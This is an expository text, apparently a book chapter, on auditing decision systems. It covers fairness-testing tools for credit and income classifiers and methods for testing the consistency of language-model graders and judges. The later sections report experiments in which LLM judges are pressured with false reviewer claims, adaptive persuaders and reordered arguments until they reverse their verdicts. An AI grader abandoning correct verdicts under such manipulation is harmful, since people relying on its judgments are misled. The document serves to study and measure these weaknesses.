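Suppose a lender's model starts at 400 points. It adds 3 points for each $1,000 of income and 10 for each year in the current job, and deducts 20 for each missed payment. It also deducts 12 if the applicant is a woman. The lender approves anyone with at least 600 points.

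| | Source case | Follow-up case |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Man | Woman |
| Income | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Years in job | 10 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 606 | 594 |
| Verdict | Approve | Refuse |

The model deducts 12 points from every woman, but changing an applicant's sex flips few verdicts. If both applicants earned $50,000, they would score 630 and 618, and both would get the loan. The verdict flips only for people who would score between 600 and 611 as men. An auditor who sees only verdicts therefore has to find people near the approval threshold, while one who sees scores can detect the deduction with any applicant. In a real model, the effect of sex may vary with other traits, so the auditor can't predict whose verdicts will flip.

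### Dependent traits and proxies

Changing only the protected attribute can produce an implausible record. The census data used in many of these studies has a column for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". If an auditor changes only a married man's sex, the result is a woman recorded as a husband. The model's output may then change because of that unusual combination rather than because of her sex.

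The auditor could change the dependent traits too. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the one-attribute requirement causal fairness and the broader one counterfactual fairness. The broader test requires the auditor to know which traits depend on the protected attribute. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a search that flips the attribute and updates the related traits. Changing "husband" to "wife" is easy, but adjusting income is harder. If employers pay women less for the same work, the auditor has to decide whether the woman in the follow-up case should earn less than the man. That depends on whether the lender's standard allows the lender to take income at face value.

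The one-attribute test also misses discrimination through proxies such as postcodes. In 2016, the software Amazon used to choose where to offer free same-day delivery excluded minority neighbourhoods. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) note in an earlier paper, also titled *Fairness Testing*, that the software did not explicitly consider race. An auditor who suspects a proxy has to vary the proxy itself or compare groups in a realistic population.

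### Random sampling

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that searches by random sampling. The auditor has to be able to run the model and list the values each trait can take, but does not need to see inside the model. Themis works as follows:

1. It draws a random value for every trait to make a person.
2. It runs the model on that person and on copies with other values of the protected attribute.
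3. If any copy gets a different verdict, it counts the person as a discriminatory instance.
4. It repeats this until its estimate of the share of such people is precise enough.

The margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is now the share found so far, r is the number of people drawn, and z depends on the confidence level. If 50 of 1,000 people are discriminatory instances, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.4 percentage points. If none are, the formula gives a misleading margin of zero, because the true share could still be about 0.3% by the rule used earlier for the benefits form.

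The researchers tested 20 versions of eight systems, and 12 of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination. They trained the systems on census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, or on German records to predict good or bad credit. One decision tree, designed not to discriminate by sex, predicted high incomes for shares of men and women that differed by only 0.52 percentage points. However, changing a person's sex changed its prediction in 11.27% of cases. These changes must have favoured one sex in about 5.9% of cases and the other in about 5.4%, so they almost cancelled out in the averages.

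Galhotra and colleagues prove that the share of people whose verdicts flip can't be smaller than the difference between the groups' averages. This bound can be used to check an audit's estimates. For one model, they report a difference of 8.90% between the sexes but flips in only 7.20% of cases, so at least one of those estimates must be wrong by 0.85 points or more.

Themis can also change several traits together. For the same decision tree, changing some combination of sex, race and marital status flipped the verdict for 77.2% of people. Such figures need careful interpretation, because each added trait gives the model more chances to fail and can never lower the share. Once the share for one set of traits exceeds the auditor's limit, Themis therefore skips every larger set that contains those traits. This cut the number of tests for flips by an average factor of 148.

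### Searching around each hit

When discriminatory instances are rare, most random tests find none. Aequitas, Udeshi and colleagues' tool, starts with a random global search, then runs a local search around each discriminatory instance it finds. The local search changes one unprotected trait by one unit, tests the resulting instance, and continues from there. The most developed version gradually shifts its search towards the traits and directions of change that have produced more discriminatory instances.

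This works because a model usually gives similar people similar verdicts, so discriminatory instances tend to cluster. In the invented credit model, an auditor who finds the applicant with an income of $42,000 will also find flips at $40,000, $41,000 and $43,000.

Aequitas needs no more access than Themis. The researchers tried it on six classifiers that predicted income from census data, with sex as the protected attribute. For a classifier designed to be fair, random sampling took 1,590 seconds to find 10,000 discriminatory instances, and the most developed version of Aequitas took 228 seconds. For an ordinary classifier of the same type, the times were 7,160 and 2,190 seconds.

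If the global search finds nothing, the local search has no starting point. Udeshi and colleagues retrained a decision tree on some of the discriminatory instances they had found, which reduced the estimated share of all possible inputs that were discriminatory from 0.48% to 0.027%. A global search of 1,000 people would miss all the remaining instances about 76% of the time, compared with less than 1% before the retraining. An empty result therefore suggests that discriminatory instances are rare but does not show there are none.

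The local search also makes the hit rate useless as an estimate of how often the model discriminates. For the classifier designed to be fair, 70.32% of the people that Aequitas generated were discriminatory instances, compared with an estimated 3.86% of all possible people.

### Local explanations and gradients

Some search methods first identify the traits that drive a verdict. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes a method called SG that does this with local explanations. It runs the classifier on altered copies of one person and fits a simple model to the results. If the protected attribute matters in that model, the person is a promising place to search. SG then generates new people by reversing conditions in the simple model. Like Aequitas, it needs only the classifier's outputs, but each explanation requires extra runs, and a poor explanation misdirects the search.

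An auditor with access to a neural network's weights can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. The tool ADF uses them to move towards people whose verdicts are likely to flip, then searches nearby. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, note that gradients can become too small to guide such a search, or can lead it to a spot where no small step helps. A search that finds no counterexamples may therefore just have got stuck.

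*Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods on the same neural network, trained on the census data. Sex was the protected attribute, and each method had up to an hour.

| Method | What guides the search | Instances found |
|---|---|---|
| SG | Local explanations | 1,806 |
| Aequitas | Earlier hits | 3,484 |
| ADF | Gradients | 11,540 |
| EIDIG | Gradients | 12,503 |
| NeuronFair | Activity inside the network | 12,791 |
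| ExpGA | Local explanations and a genetic algorithm | 40,877 |
| LIMI | Realistic people near the decision boundary | 86,065 |

The largest count is 48 times the smallest for the same model. Aequitas and SG found no instances in another type of classifier trained on the census data, and Xiao and colleagues treat this as a failure of the tests. An auditor comparing two models needs to use the same method and budget for both, and even then one model's hits may be near copies of each other. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) adds that such searches typically report that violations exist, without testing whether differences between groups are statistically significant.

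### Using a related trait to guide the search

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, used eight datasets whose traits allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different rows. Their tool, CausalFT, improves existing searches by using a trait that depends on the protected attribute:

1. It estimates from the training data which traits depend directly on the protected attribute, and picks the one with the strongest effect. In the census data, for example, age directly affects marital status.
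2. It lets the two people in a pair differ in both the protected attribute and the chosen trait, and the search changes only their other traits.
3. A pair that differs in both is not a valid test, so the tool looks in the real test data for someone who differs from either person only in the protected attribute. It discards anyone it cannot match.

Du and Chen added CausalFT to six search methods, including ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG and ExpGA. They tested each with four models and 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and scored the results on three measures. Adding CausalFT improved the original method's score in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%) and took at most about 270 extra seconds. In 64% of comparisons, CausalFT also beat a method that chose the related trait by correlation.

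The gains were frequent but often small. CausalFT found up to 420 more discriminatory instances when each search generated 10,000 people. For one neural network trained on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, it raised ADF's hit rate from 27.2% to 28.4%. Two of the three measures were differences between groups of generated people, and a larger difference counted as a better result. Those differences depend on which people the search generates, so they don't show how the model treats real applicants.

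The matching step keeps the pairs realistic, but it weakens the case for a search. As Du and Chen describe it, every surviving pair contains a real record and a variant that differs only in the protected attribute. An auditor could create all such pairs by changing that attribute in each real record. For sex in the census test data, that would take only about 13,600 changes.

CausalFT does not solve the problem of proxies either. It uses the related trait to guide the search, but a valid pair still differs only in the protected attribute.

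### Impossible and rare people

Many generated people could not exist. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing some traits without changing correlated ones, such as age without education, can create unrealistic cases. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model approving a loan to a 10-year-old. A lender could reasonably dismiss a counterexample involving an impossible applicant.

LIMI, the tool by Xiao and colleagues, is designed to produce realistic people with a generator, a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into rows resembling real data. LIMI first generates a million people and records the model's decision on each. It then finds an approximate boundary, in the space of the generator's random numbers, between people the model accepts and people it rejects. Finally, it moves each person's random numbers to that boundary, generates a person there and one on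 either side, and changes their protected attribute. The method needs only the model's outputs and a sample of real data. Training the generator took 13 minutes on average.

Xiao and colleagues measured realism by comparing the generated people with the original data, one column at a time and in pairs of columns. LIMI scored above 80% on every dataset and beat the other methods. But this score describes the whole collection, which can resemble the population on average and still include a few impossible people, so the auditor has to check each person before reporting a counterexample.

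Favouring typical people also has a drawback, because a search that stays close to the data may miss minorities. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) points out that fairness is especially important for minorities, and that representative data on them may be hard to collect. An auditor should reject impossible applicants but keep rare ones, because a requirement that covers every applicant also covers unusual ones.

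### Searching a neural network with a solver

The methods described so far can find discriminatory instances but cannot prove that there are none. A solver can sometimes do both. Huang and colleagues built PyFair, which checks neural networks using concolic execution, the path-by-path search described earlier for tax rules. PyFair needs the network's complete weights.

PyFair joins two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same unprotected attributes but different values of the protected attribute, and the solver looks for an input on which their verdicts differ. In a small example with one protected and one unprotected attribute, PyFair found such an input in its seventh round. With the unprotected attribute at 2, changing the protected attribute from 1 to 0 changed the verdict.

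The search is slow because there are so many paths to check. In the networks that Huang and colleagues tested, many of the units are either on or off for a given input, and each combination is a separate path. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but often not enough to finish the search.

Huang and colleagues use "witness" for the discriminatory pair itself, and distinguish four outcomes:

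- **Witness found:** the solver produced a pair with different verdicts, so the network breaks the requirement.
- **No witness found:** the search ended without finding a pair, but it did not cover every possibility.
- **Verified fair:** the solver ruled out every path, using an exact description of the network's decisions and of the allowed inputs.
- **Inconclusive:** the search ran out of time.

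The PyFair study first tested 25 networks with PyCT, the tool on which PyFair is based. PyCT starts with one person and varies that person's protected attribute, and it could try up to 1,500 people for each network. The study then used PyFair's joined network in three further experiments.

| Experiment | Networks | Witness found | No witness found | Verified fair | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
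| PyCT, one protected attribute | 25 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PyFair, several protected attributes | 17 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PyFair, before and after retraining for fairness | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyFair, networks made to ignore age | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool, found witnesses in 19 of the 25 networks with a 30-minute limit per network. PyCT found witnesses in five networks where Fairify did not, but some of its runs took much longer, and the researchers measured the two tools' times differently.

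Fairify also found a witness that PyCT missed, in a network trained on German credit data. Random changes of sex in repeated samples had flipped none of that network's verdicts. PyCT tried all 1,500 people in a recorded time of 14.5 hours, and PyFair searched for about half an hour, but neither found a witness. An auditor who used only those three methods might have wrongly concluded that the network was fair.

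Sampling missed other failures. In four networks trained on bank marketing data, changing age flipped no verdicts in 100 rounds of 100 sampled people, but PyCT found a witness in each network. In the third experiment, retraining reduced the share of sampled verdicts that flipped from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, depending on the method, but PyFair still found a witness in every retrained network. Those searches took four to seven hours each.

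For the last experiment, the researchers set all the weights attached to age to zero, so age could not affect the verdict. PyFair confirmed this in 40 seconds for one network and in 29 minutes 58 seconds for another. It reached its 30-minute limit on the other three, although the zero weights were enough to show that age had no effect. This method is therefore unlikely to be practical for fully verifying a large commercial model.

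A verified result applies only to the solver's description of the network, which may ignore rounding in the real program. The solver may also return impossible cases if the description leaves out a restriction on the inputs, as in the search of French housing benefits. A network that PyFair has verified as fair may still discriminate through a proxy.

### Certifying fairness for some people

An auditor may be able to prove that a model is fair to some people even when it is not fair to everyone. Calzavara and colleagues do this for decision trees and for forests, which combine the verdicts of many trees. Their method first finds regions of the input space that together include everyone whose verdict could flip. It then looks for simple conditions that keep a person outside all of these regions. In one of their examples, customers with a monthly salary above $4,000 get the same answer to a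 loan request regardless of gender.

The invented credit model has a similar guarantee. An applicant with no missed payments and an income of at least $71,000 scores at least 613 as a man and 601 as a woman, even in the first year of a job, so the lender approves the applicant either way.

The method needs the complete trees. It starts with short conditions and adds more complex ones, so an auditor can stop early and still rely on every condition found so far. Failing to find a condition that covers a person does not prove discrimination, because the search may have stopped too soon or the regions may have been too wide.

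*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local certificates, which often cover only people similar to chosen examples, from global ones, which cover all possible people. It also points out that verification does not make a model fairer, and proposes training neural networks to meet the fairness requirement from the start. A developer who instead retrains a model after an audit has to certify it again, because the old proof applies only to the old weights.

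## Testing language models that grade text or give verdicts

An auditor can change one number at a time in the input to a credit model, but a single edit to the prose given to a language model can change the wording, the tone and the facts at once. The auditor has to work out which of those changes matter under the standard the model applies.

Companies use language models to grade the output of other programs. The ratings help them compare products, choose training data or decide whether to release a new version. These graders usually follow a short written criterion, such as "rate how concise the summary is from 1 to 5".

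How an edit should change a score depends on the criterion. Suppose a summary says that a council approved its budget, and an auditor adds a sentence giving the amount and the vote. A grader of concision should lower the score. A grader of coverage, meaning how many of the main points the summary includes, should raise it if the new sentence adds main points that were missing. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, use these two criteria to show that no single relation for added detail suits every grader. Formatting raises the same problem, because it doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful to its source but may affect how professional the summary looks.

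### A fixed set of tests

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a free tool from the research organisation RAND that applies the same kinds of test to any grader. One language model writes altered versions of some graded texts, a person can accept, edit or reject them, and the grader then grades what remains. The main tests are as follows:

- The tool rewrites a text so that it clearly breaks the criterion or deserves the opposite label. The grade must change.
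- It changes only the layout, by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. The grade must stay the same.
- It paraphrases the text. The grade must stay the same.
- It makes the text longer or shorter without changing the facts. The grade must stay the same.
- It submits the same text again. The grade must stay the same.

The first test is needed because a grader that gives every text the same grade passes the other four.

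Dev and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They took ten texts from each of three collections: student essays graded from 1 to 6, responses that may be harmful, and responses to requests that may endanger public safety. The table shows how often, on average, the four models' grades matched the expected ones.

| Test | Student essays | Harmful content | Public safety |
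|---|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Made longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Meaning reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. On average, this holds for the essays and the harmful content, but paraphrases did more damage in the public safety tests. The essay results are also hard to interpret because the graders did about as badly when they received the same essay again. With ten essays per test, a single grade moves a model's score by ten points.

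The tool also compares each grade with an expected grade. A grader that always gives an essay 4 when the expected grade is 3 therefore fails every consistency test on that essay, even though its grade never changes. To find changed verdicts, an auditor should compare the grader's verdict on the altered text with its verdict on the original.

The tool can also alter the record of an AI agent's actions by adding or removing a rule violation. For 16 records with an added violation, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each gave the expected verdict on 14, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 11. For 16 records edited to comply with the rules, Gemini gave the expected verdict on 12 and the other three models on 15 each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added violations before the test, partly because the model meant to write the violations had safety restrictions.

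### Deriving tests from the grader's purpose

The harness requires a longer text to get the same grade, so a concision grader would fail for correctly giving a different one. Ludwick and Hsiao's tool, SANE, avoids this by deriving new tests for each grader from six general requirements.

Ludwick and Hsiao call these monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. Monotonicity is the kind of relation used in the bail tests, and robustness is a form of invariance. The other four terms are explained here in their usual senses. Subadditivity means that two things together score no more than the sum of their separate scores. A repeatable grader gives the same text the same score each time. A grader with good dynamic range gives clearly different texts clearly different scores. If a calibrated grader gives many claims an 80% chance of being true, about 80%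 of them are true.

SANE works in five steps:

1. An AI agent, running on Claude Opus 5 in the experiments, reads the grader's criterion, its code and some typical texts.
2. It lists the abilities that the grader needs. A toxicity grader, for example, must recognise insults that contain no swear words.
3. It applies the general requirements to each ability and writes recipes. Each recipe states an alteration and its expected effect on the score.
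4. It carries out each recipe on typical texts. A recipe and the resulting test cases make up a test family.
5. GPT-5.2 checks the recipe and ten of its cases, voting three times on each question.

A test case must meet three conditions. The recipe must fit the grader's purpose, the altered text must contain the intended change, and the expected effect must hold for that particular text. Suppose the recipe is to delete a sentence from a summary, which should lower the score. This recipe fits a grader that scores coverage, but not one that scores politeness. Even with a coverage grader, a case fails the second condition if the agent rewords the sentence instead of deleting it. It fails the third if the deleted sentence only repeated an earlier point, because the summary still covers as much as before.

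In symbols, A, Z and I each equal 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 if it does not. A case is valid only if

A × Z × I = 1

SANE keeps a family if at least six of its ten sampled cases are valid.

One of the generated cases for the toxicity grader starts with a neutral summary about an environmental assessment of a neighbourhood. The altered version adds that the local residents' association functions at roughly the level of a daycare room, and that anything sent to it should have very large print and pictures. The recipe requires

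s(altered) ≥ s(original) − ε

where s is the toxicity score and ε is a small allowance for random variation. All three votes accepted the case on every condition.

A grader can satisfy this relation without detecting the insult. If it gives both texts a toxicity score of zero, it still passes. To catch this failure, the recipe would have to require a higher score for the altered text.

Ludwick and Hsiao generated tests for graders of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. They compared these tests with seven fixed recipes from the Judge Reliability Harness. Both tools used Claude Opus 5, without human review.

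| Stage | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate test families | 133 | 35 |
| Recipe fits the grader's purpose | 108 | 25 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE found faults in all five graders, while the harness found none in the professionalism and toxicity graders. SANE's advantage came from writing more recipes. About 57% of SANE's potential cases were valid, compared with 61% for the harness. Among SANE's cases with a suitable recipe, 29% did not make the intended change.

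The difference would shrink if all ten cases in a family had to be valid. SANE would keep 22 families, 8 of which found a fault, and the harness would keep 14, 7 of which did. The count of 31 may also include chance results, because one failed case is enough for a family to count and each grader ran only once on each text.

No person checked the validation. Three votes by GPT-5.2 can remove some of its random errors, but not a mistake it makes every time. As Rhodes found with rules that need judgment, even different models can agree on a wrong label. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that they would need human annotation to measure the panel's errors, which could change the number of reported faults.

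A comparison with human labels gives better evidence that the tests measure something real. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed 165 of SANE's faithfulness tests, and again by how well their scores separated summaries people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.852, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For 55 tests from the harness, it was 0.100. The 11 models did not include Claude Opus 5, which wrote the tests, or GPT-5.2, which checked them.

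That result covers only one criterion. It is also stronger evidence for the ranking than for the individual failures, because a set of tests can rank models correctly even if some of the faults it reports are not real. It does not show how a grader would respond to text written to deceive it.

### Comparing two answers

Some graders choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Two relations apply to these graders, whatever criterion they use. Swapping the order of the answers must not change which one wins, and a grader's preferences among several answers must fit a single ranking, which may include ties.

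*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both relations on 13 models. It used 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question, and showed every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were closer in quality.

Let yᵢⱼ be the verdict when answer i comes before answer j. It is 1 if the grader prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent grader gives yᵢⱼ = −yⱼᵢ. The first measure is the share of the 15 pairs that break this rule. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking.

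A grader with a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, can still pass the order test on all three pairs. Reversing its preference on one pair would remove the cycle, but would require changing two verdicts because the grader judged that pair in both orders.

A pair that fails the order test also counts against the grader on the second measure, because at least one of its two verdicts has to change. The second measure is therefore at least 15 times the first, and the last column of the table shows this minimum.

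| Judge | Order failures, easy set | Order failures, hard set | Changes needed per question, hard set | Minimum due to order failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

For these models, order failures account for almost all of the changes needed, so the second measure adds little evidence of preference cycles. According to the paper's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but in the detailed results GPT-5-Chat fails the order test on 43.6% of hard pairs.

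The figures for people are not directly comparable with those for models. Each model judged both orders of a pair, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so the figures for people reflect disagreement between them as well as the effect of order.

The measures appear to track accuracy. On 599 questions with known preferences, models with more inconsistencies made more errors, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the order measure and 0.88 for the ranking measure. However, a grader that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both measures.

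Feng and colleagues suspected that the models changed their criteria from one pair to the next. Order failures fell by 16.1% when a model first wrote a rubric for each question and used it for every pair. This supports the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. Having several copies of a model debate raised Qwen3-4B's order failures on the hard set from 38.6% to 65.1%.

A model can also rank two answers differently when it scores them separately than when it compares them directly. GPT-5-Chat's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons on 77.7% of pairs in the easy set and 41.5% in the hard set.

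### Retelling a moral dispute

Moral disputes make it harder to tell which edits should leave a verdict unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on stories from Reddit. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Rewriting the narration changed 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for surface edits.

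The 24.3% figure combines two kinds of rewrite, only one of which changed the viewpoint. The first told the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The second stayed in the first person but removed the forum's slang and replaced its usual question, whether the narrator is an "asshole", with "Am I at fault?" This second rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, which suggests that much of the effect may have nothing to do with viewpoint.

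The new question also applies a slightly different standard. Someone who refuses to help a friend move house may be unkind without being at fault, so a model that gives different answers to the two questions may be applying each standard correctly. To test the effect of viewpoint alone, an auditor could compare the two rewritten versions with each other, using the same question and the same possible verdicts for both.

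Changing an account from first to third person can alter the evidence even when the events stay the same, because it gives the reader different reasons to believe them. If a narrator writes "I shouted because she had been insulting me all evening", a careful reader may wonder whether the narrator is exaggerating. The insults read more like an established fact when an unnamed third party writes "the main person shouted because she had been insulting them all evening".

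Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can change how responsible people seem, how clear their intentions are and how distant they feel from the reader, all of which may matter morally. Their reviewers found that a rewrite can preserve the central conflict, but it may still change some relevant details. If the auditor tells the model to treat everything in the story as true, doubts about the narrator's honesty no longer justify a different verdict.

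Some edits in the study deliberately added reasons. In one story, caffeine has often made a man's girlfriend anxious, so he questions her decision to drink caffeinated tea. The original ends with him asking whether he was wrong. When the story instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from blaming no one to blaming him.

The new sentence is irrelevant if the standard concerns only how he treated his girlfriend, because he wrote it afterwards, but his lack of doubt could count against him if the standard also covers his attitude. The same problem affects the edits in which the narrator says that most people think they overreacted, which increased the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Other people's opinions are weak evidence about the narrator's behaviour, but a model may reasonably give them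 some weight.

### Changing how the auditor asks

Changing only the instructions leaves the story untouched, which avoids these disputes about evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three such changes on 100 unedited stories. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Sending the story with no instructions gave a different result in 55.0% of cases.

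GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three repeated runs on 96.1% of the stories, but moving the instructions flipped 39% of its verdicts. An auditor who only repeated the original request would have thought its verdicts very stable.

The researchers chose the 100 stories in equal numbers from four verdicts, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection blamed only the other person. Those verdicts were the most stable, so the instruction changes would probably flip a smaller share of verdicts in the full collection. The 22.8% and 22.5% figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 24.3% for rewritten stories.

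The 55.0% figure needs even more caution because a model with no instructions has not been asked for a verdict. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice, and 21.0% assigned no blame. Only the narrator was blamed in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% under the original instructions. Another language model had to classify each reply as one of the five verdicts. Two people who classified a sample agreed on only 66.1% of replies, but they agreed on 88.7% when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator.

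Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts when stories were edited. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking on a larger sample of original and edited stories, and 19.4% of the verdicts flipped overall.

The first two instruction changes are better tests for an auditor than the third. In those two, the model is asked for the same verdict on the same facts, so a stable difference between its answers is hard to defend.

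### Challenging a verdict

A verdict may also change because someone disputes it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, separates changes that carry no information from challenges to the verdict. It covers GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.6 Opus, Grok-4.1, Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged safety, toxicity, political responses and whether AI wrote a text, across 14 tasks, half with two possible verdicts and half with a scale from 1 to 5.

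The researchers made three changes that carried no information. They repeated the request, added a random string of characters with an instruction to ignore it, and reversed the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over the three, each model's verdicts changed between 2% and 9% of the time. On the five-point scale, a move from 4 to 2 counted as a changed verdict, but a move from 4 to 3 did not.

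They then challenged each verdict for up to ten conversational turns. The next table shows the lowest and highest task averages across the nine models.

| Challenge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 10–45% |
| A counterargument | 2–44% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 4–47% |
| A false claim that three reviewers disagree | 19–71% |
| A mixture of these four | 16–64% |
| Arguments that another model adapts to each reply | 62–91% |

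The last figure includes every verdict that at least one of three persuading models changed, each in a separate conversation. With one conversation per verdict, the persuader had changed about half of the verdicts by the tenth turn.

These challenges differ in how much reason they give to reconsider. Mild doubt adds no information about the case, so a model has little reason to change its verdict. A counterargument, however, may point out a real mistake. The claim about three reviewers was false, but the model had no way to check it, and a human judge might also reconsider after hearing that three colleagues disagreed. The changes in the table should therefore not all be counted as the same kind of failure.

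On the five datasets with correct labels, between 56% and 63% of changes moved away from the label for the first five challenges, and 70% did for the adaptive one. This shows that the challenges usually made the models less accurate, but not that the models were more easily persuaded when they were right.

Suppose a model gives 70 correct and 30 incorrect yes-or-no verdicts, then reverses half of each group when challenged. It turns 35 correct verdicts into mistakes and corrects 15 mistakes, so 70% of the changes are harmful and accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, even though the model was equally likely to reverse correct and incorrect verdicts. To find out whether a model can tell good challenges from bad ones, an auditor should compare the share of correct verdicts it reverses with the share of incorrect verdicts it reverses.

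The researchers chose mostly borderline cases, which raised some of the figures. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the first five challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often. The adaptive persuader changed about 70% of verdicts on both samples.

Models that gave consistent verdicts on repeated requests could still change them under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts when the researchers added no information, the lowest rate, but 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine models was a better warning sign, because verdicts were most likely to change later in the cases where the models initially disagreed. An auditor with a limited budget could look for weak verdicts in those cases first.

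Most graders return one verdict per request, and nobody challenges it. For these systems, *Jagged Judges* considers the tests without new information most relevant. The challenges matter more for systems that allow appeals, such as a moderation program that lets people dispute the removal of a post.

### Arguments in court

A system that helps decide legal cases must hear arguments from both sides. It fails if no argument can change its verdict, or if the more skilful advocate always wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studies this tension using 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

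GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and a small Mistral model. Each judge came in two versions that differed in how much they reasoned, which made 20 set-ups.

Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from different advocates. Each advocate argued for either side at random. If the choice of advocate made no difference, any two advocates should win about equally often against each other. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as

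p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 0.25.

The stronger advocate in each pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. With about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would give the leading advocate about 54% of the wins. In the pair with the largest difference, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

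A better advocate may find a legal point that the other missed, and a judge should respond to it, so these results do not show that the judges were too easily persuaded. Some evidence suggests that the content of the arguments mattered. When two copies of the same advocate model faced each other and only one had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though its advantage was usually small.

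Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments is a clearer test because it adds no legal reason to change the result. The share of trials in which the reversal changed the winner ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Only eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured the first or second position, so an auditor who looked only for such a preference would have missed many of the changes.

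Suttle and Lillis compared these changes with how often each judge repeated its usual answer when it received no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget gave its usual answer 97% of the time, but reversing the order of the arguments changed 18% of its results, so order very probably mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 90% of the time, so ordinary variation could account for much of the 11% of its results that changed. Repeating the same two arguments in the same order would have been a better comparison for both judges.

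A judge with a low persuadability score can still be a poor judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, yet reversing the order changed more of its results than any other judge's. When it received only an argument against its original answer, it switched sides in 82% of trials. It probably scored low because it couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was stronger, so the better advocate gained little.

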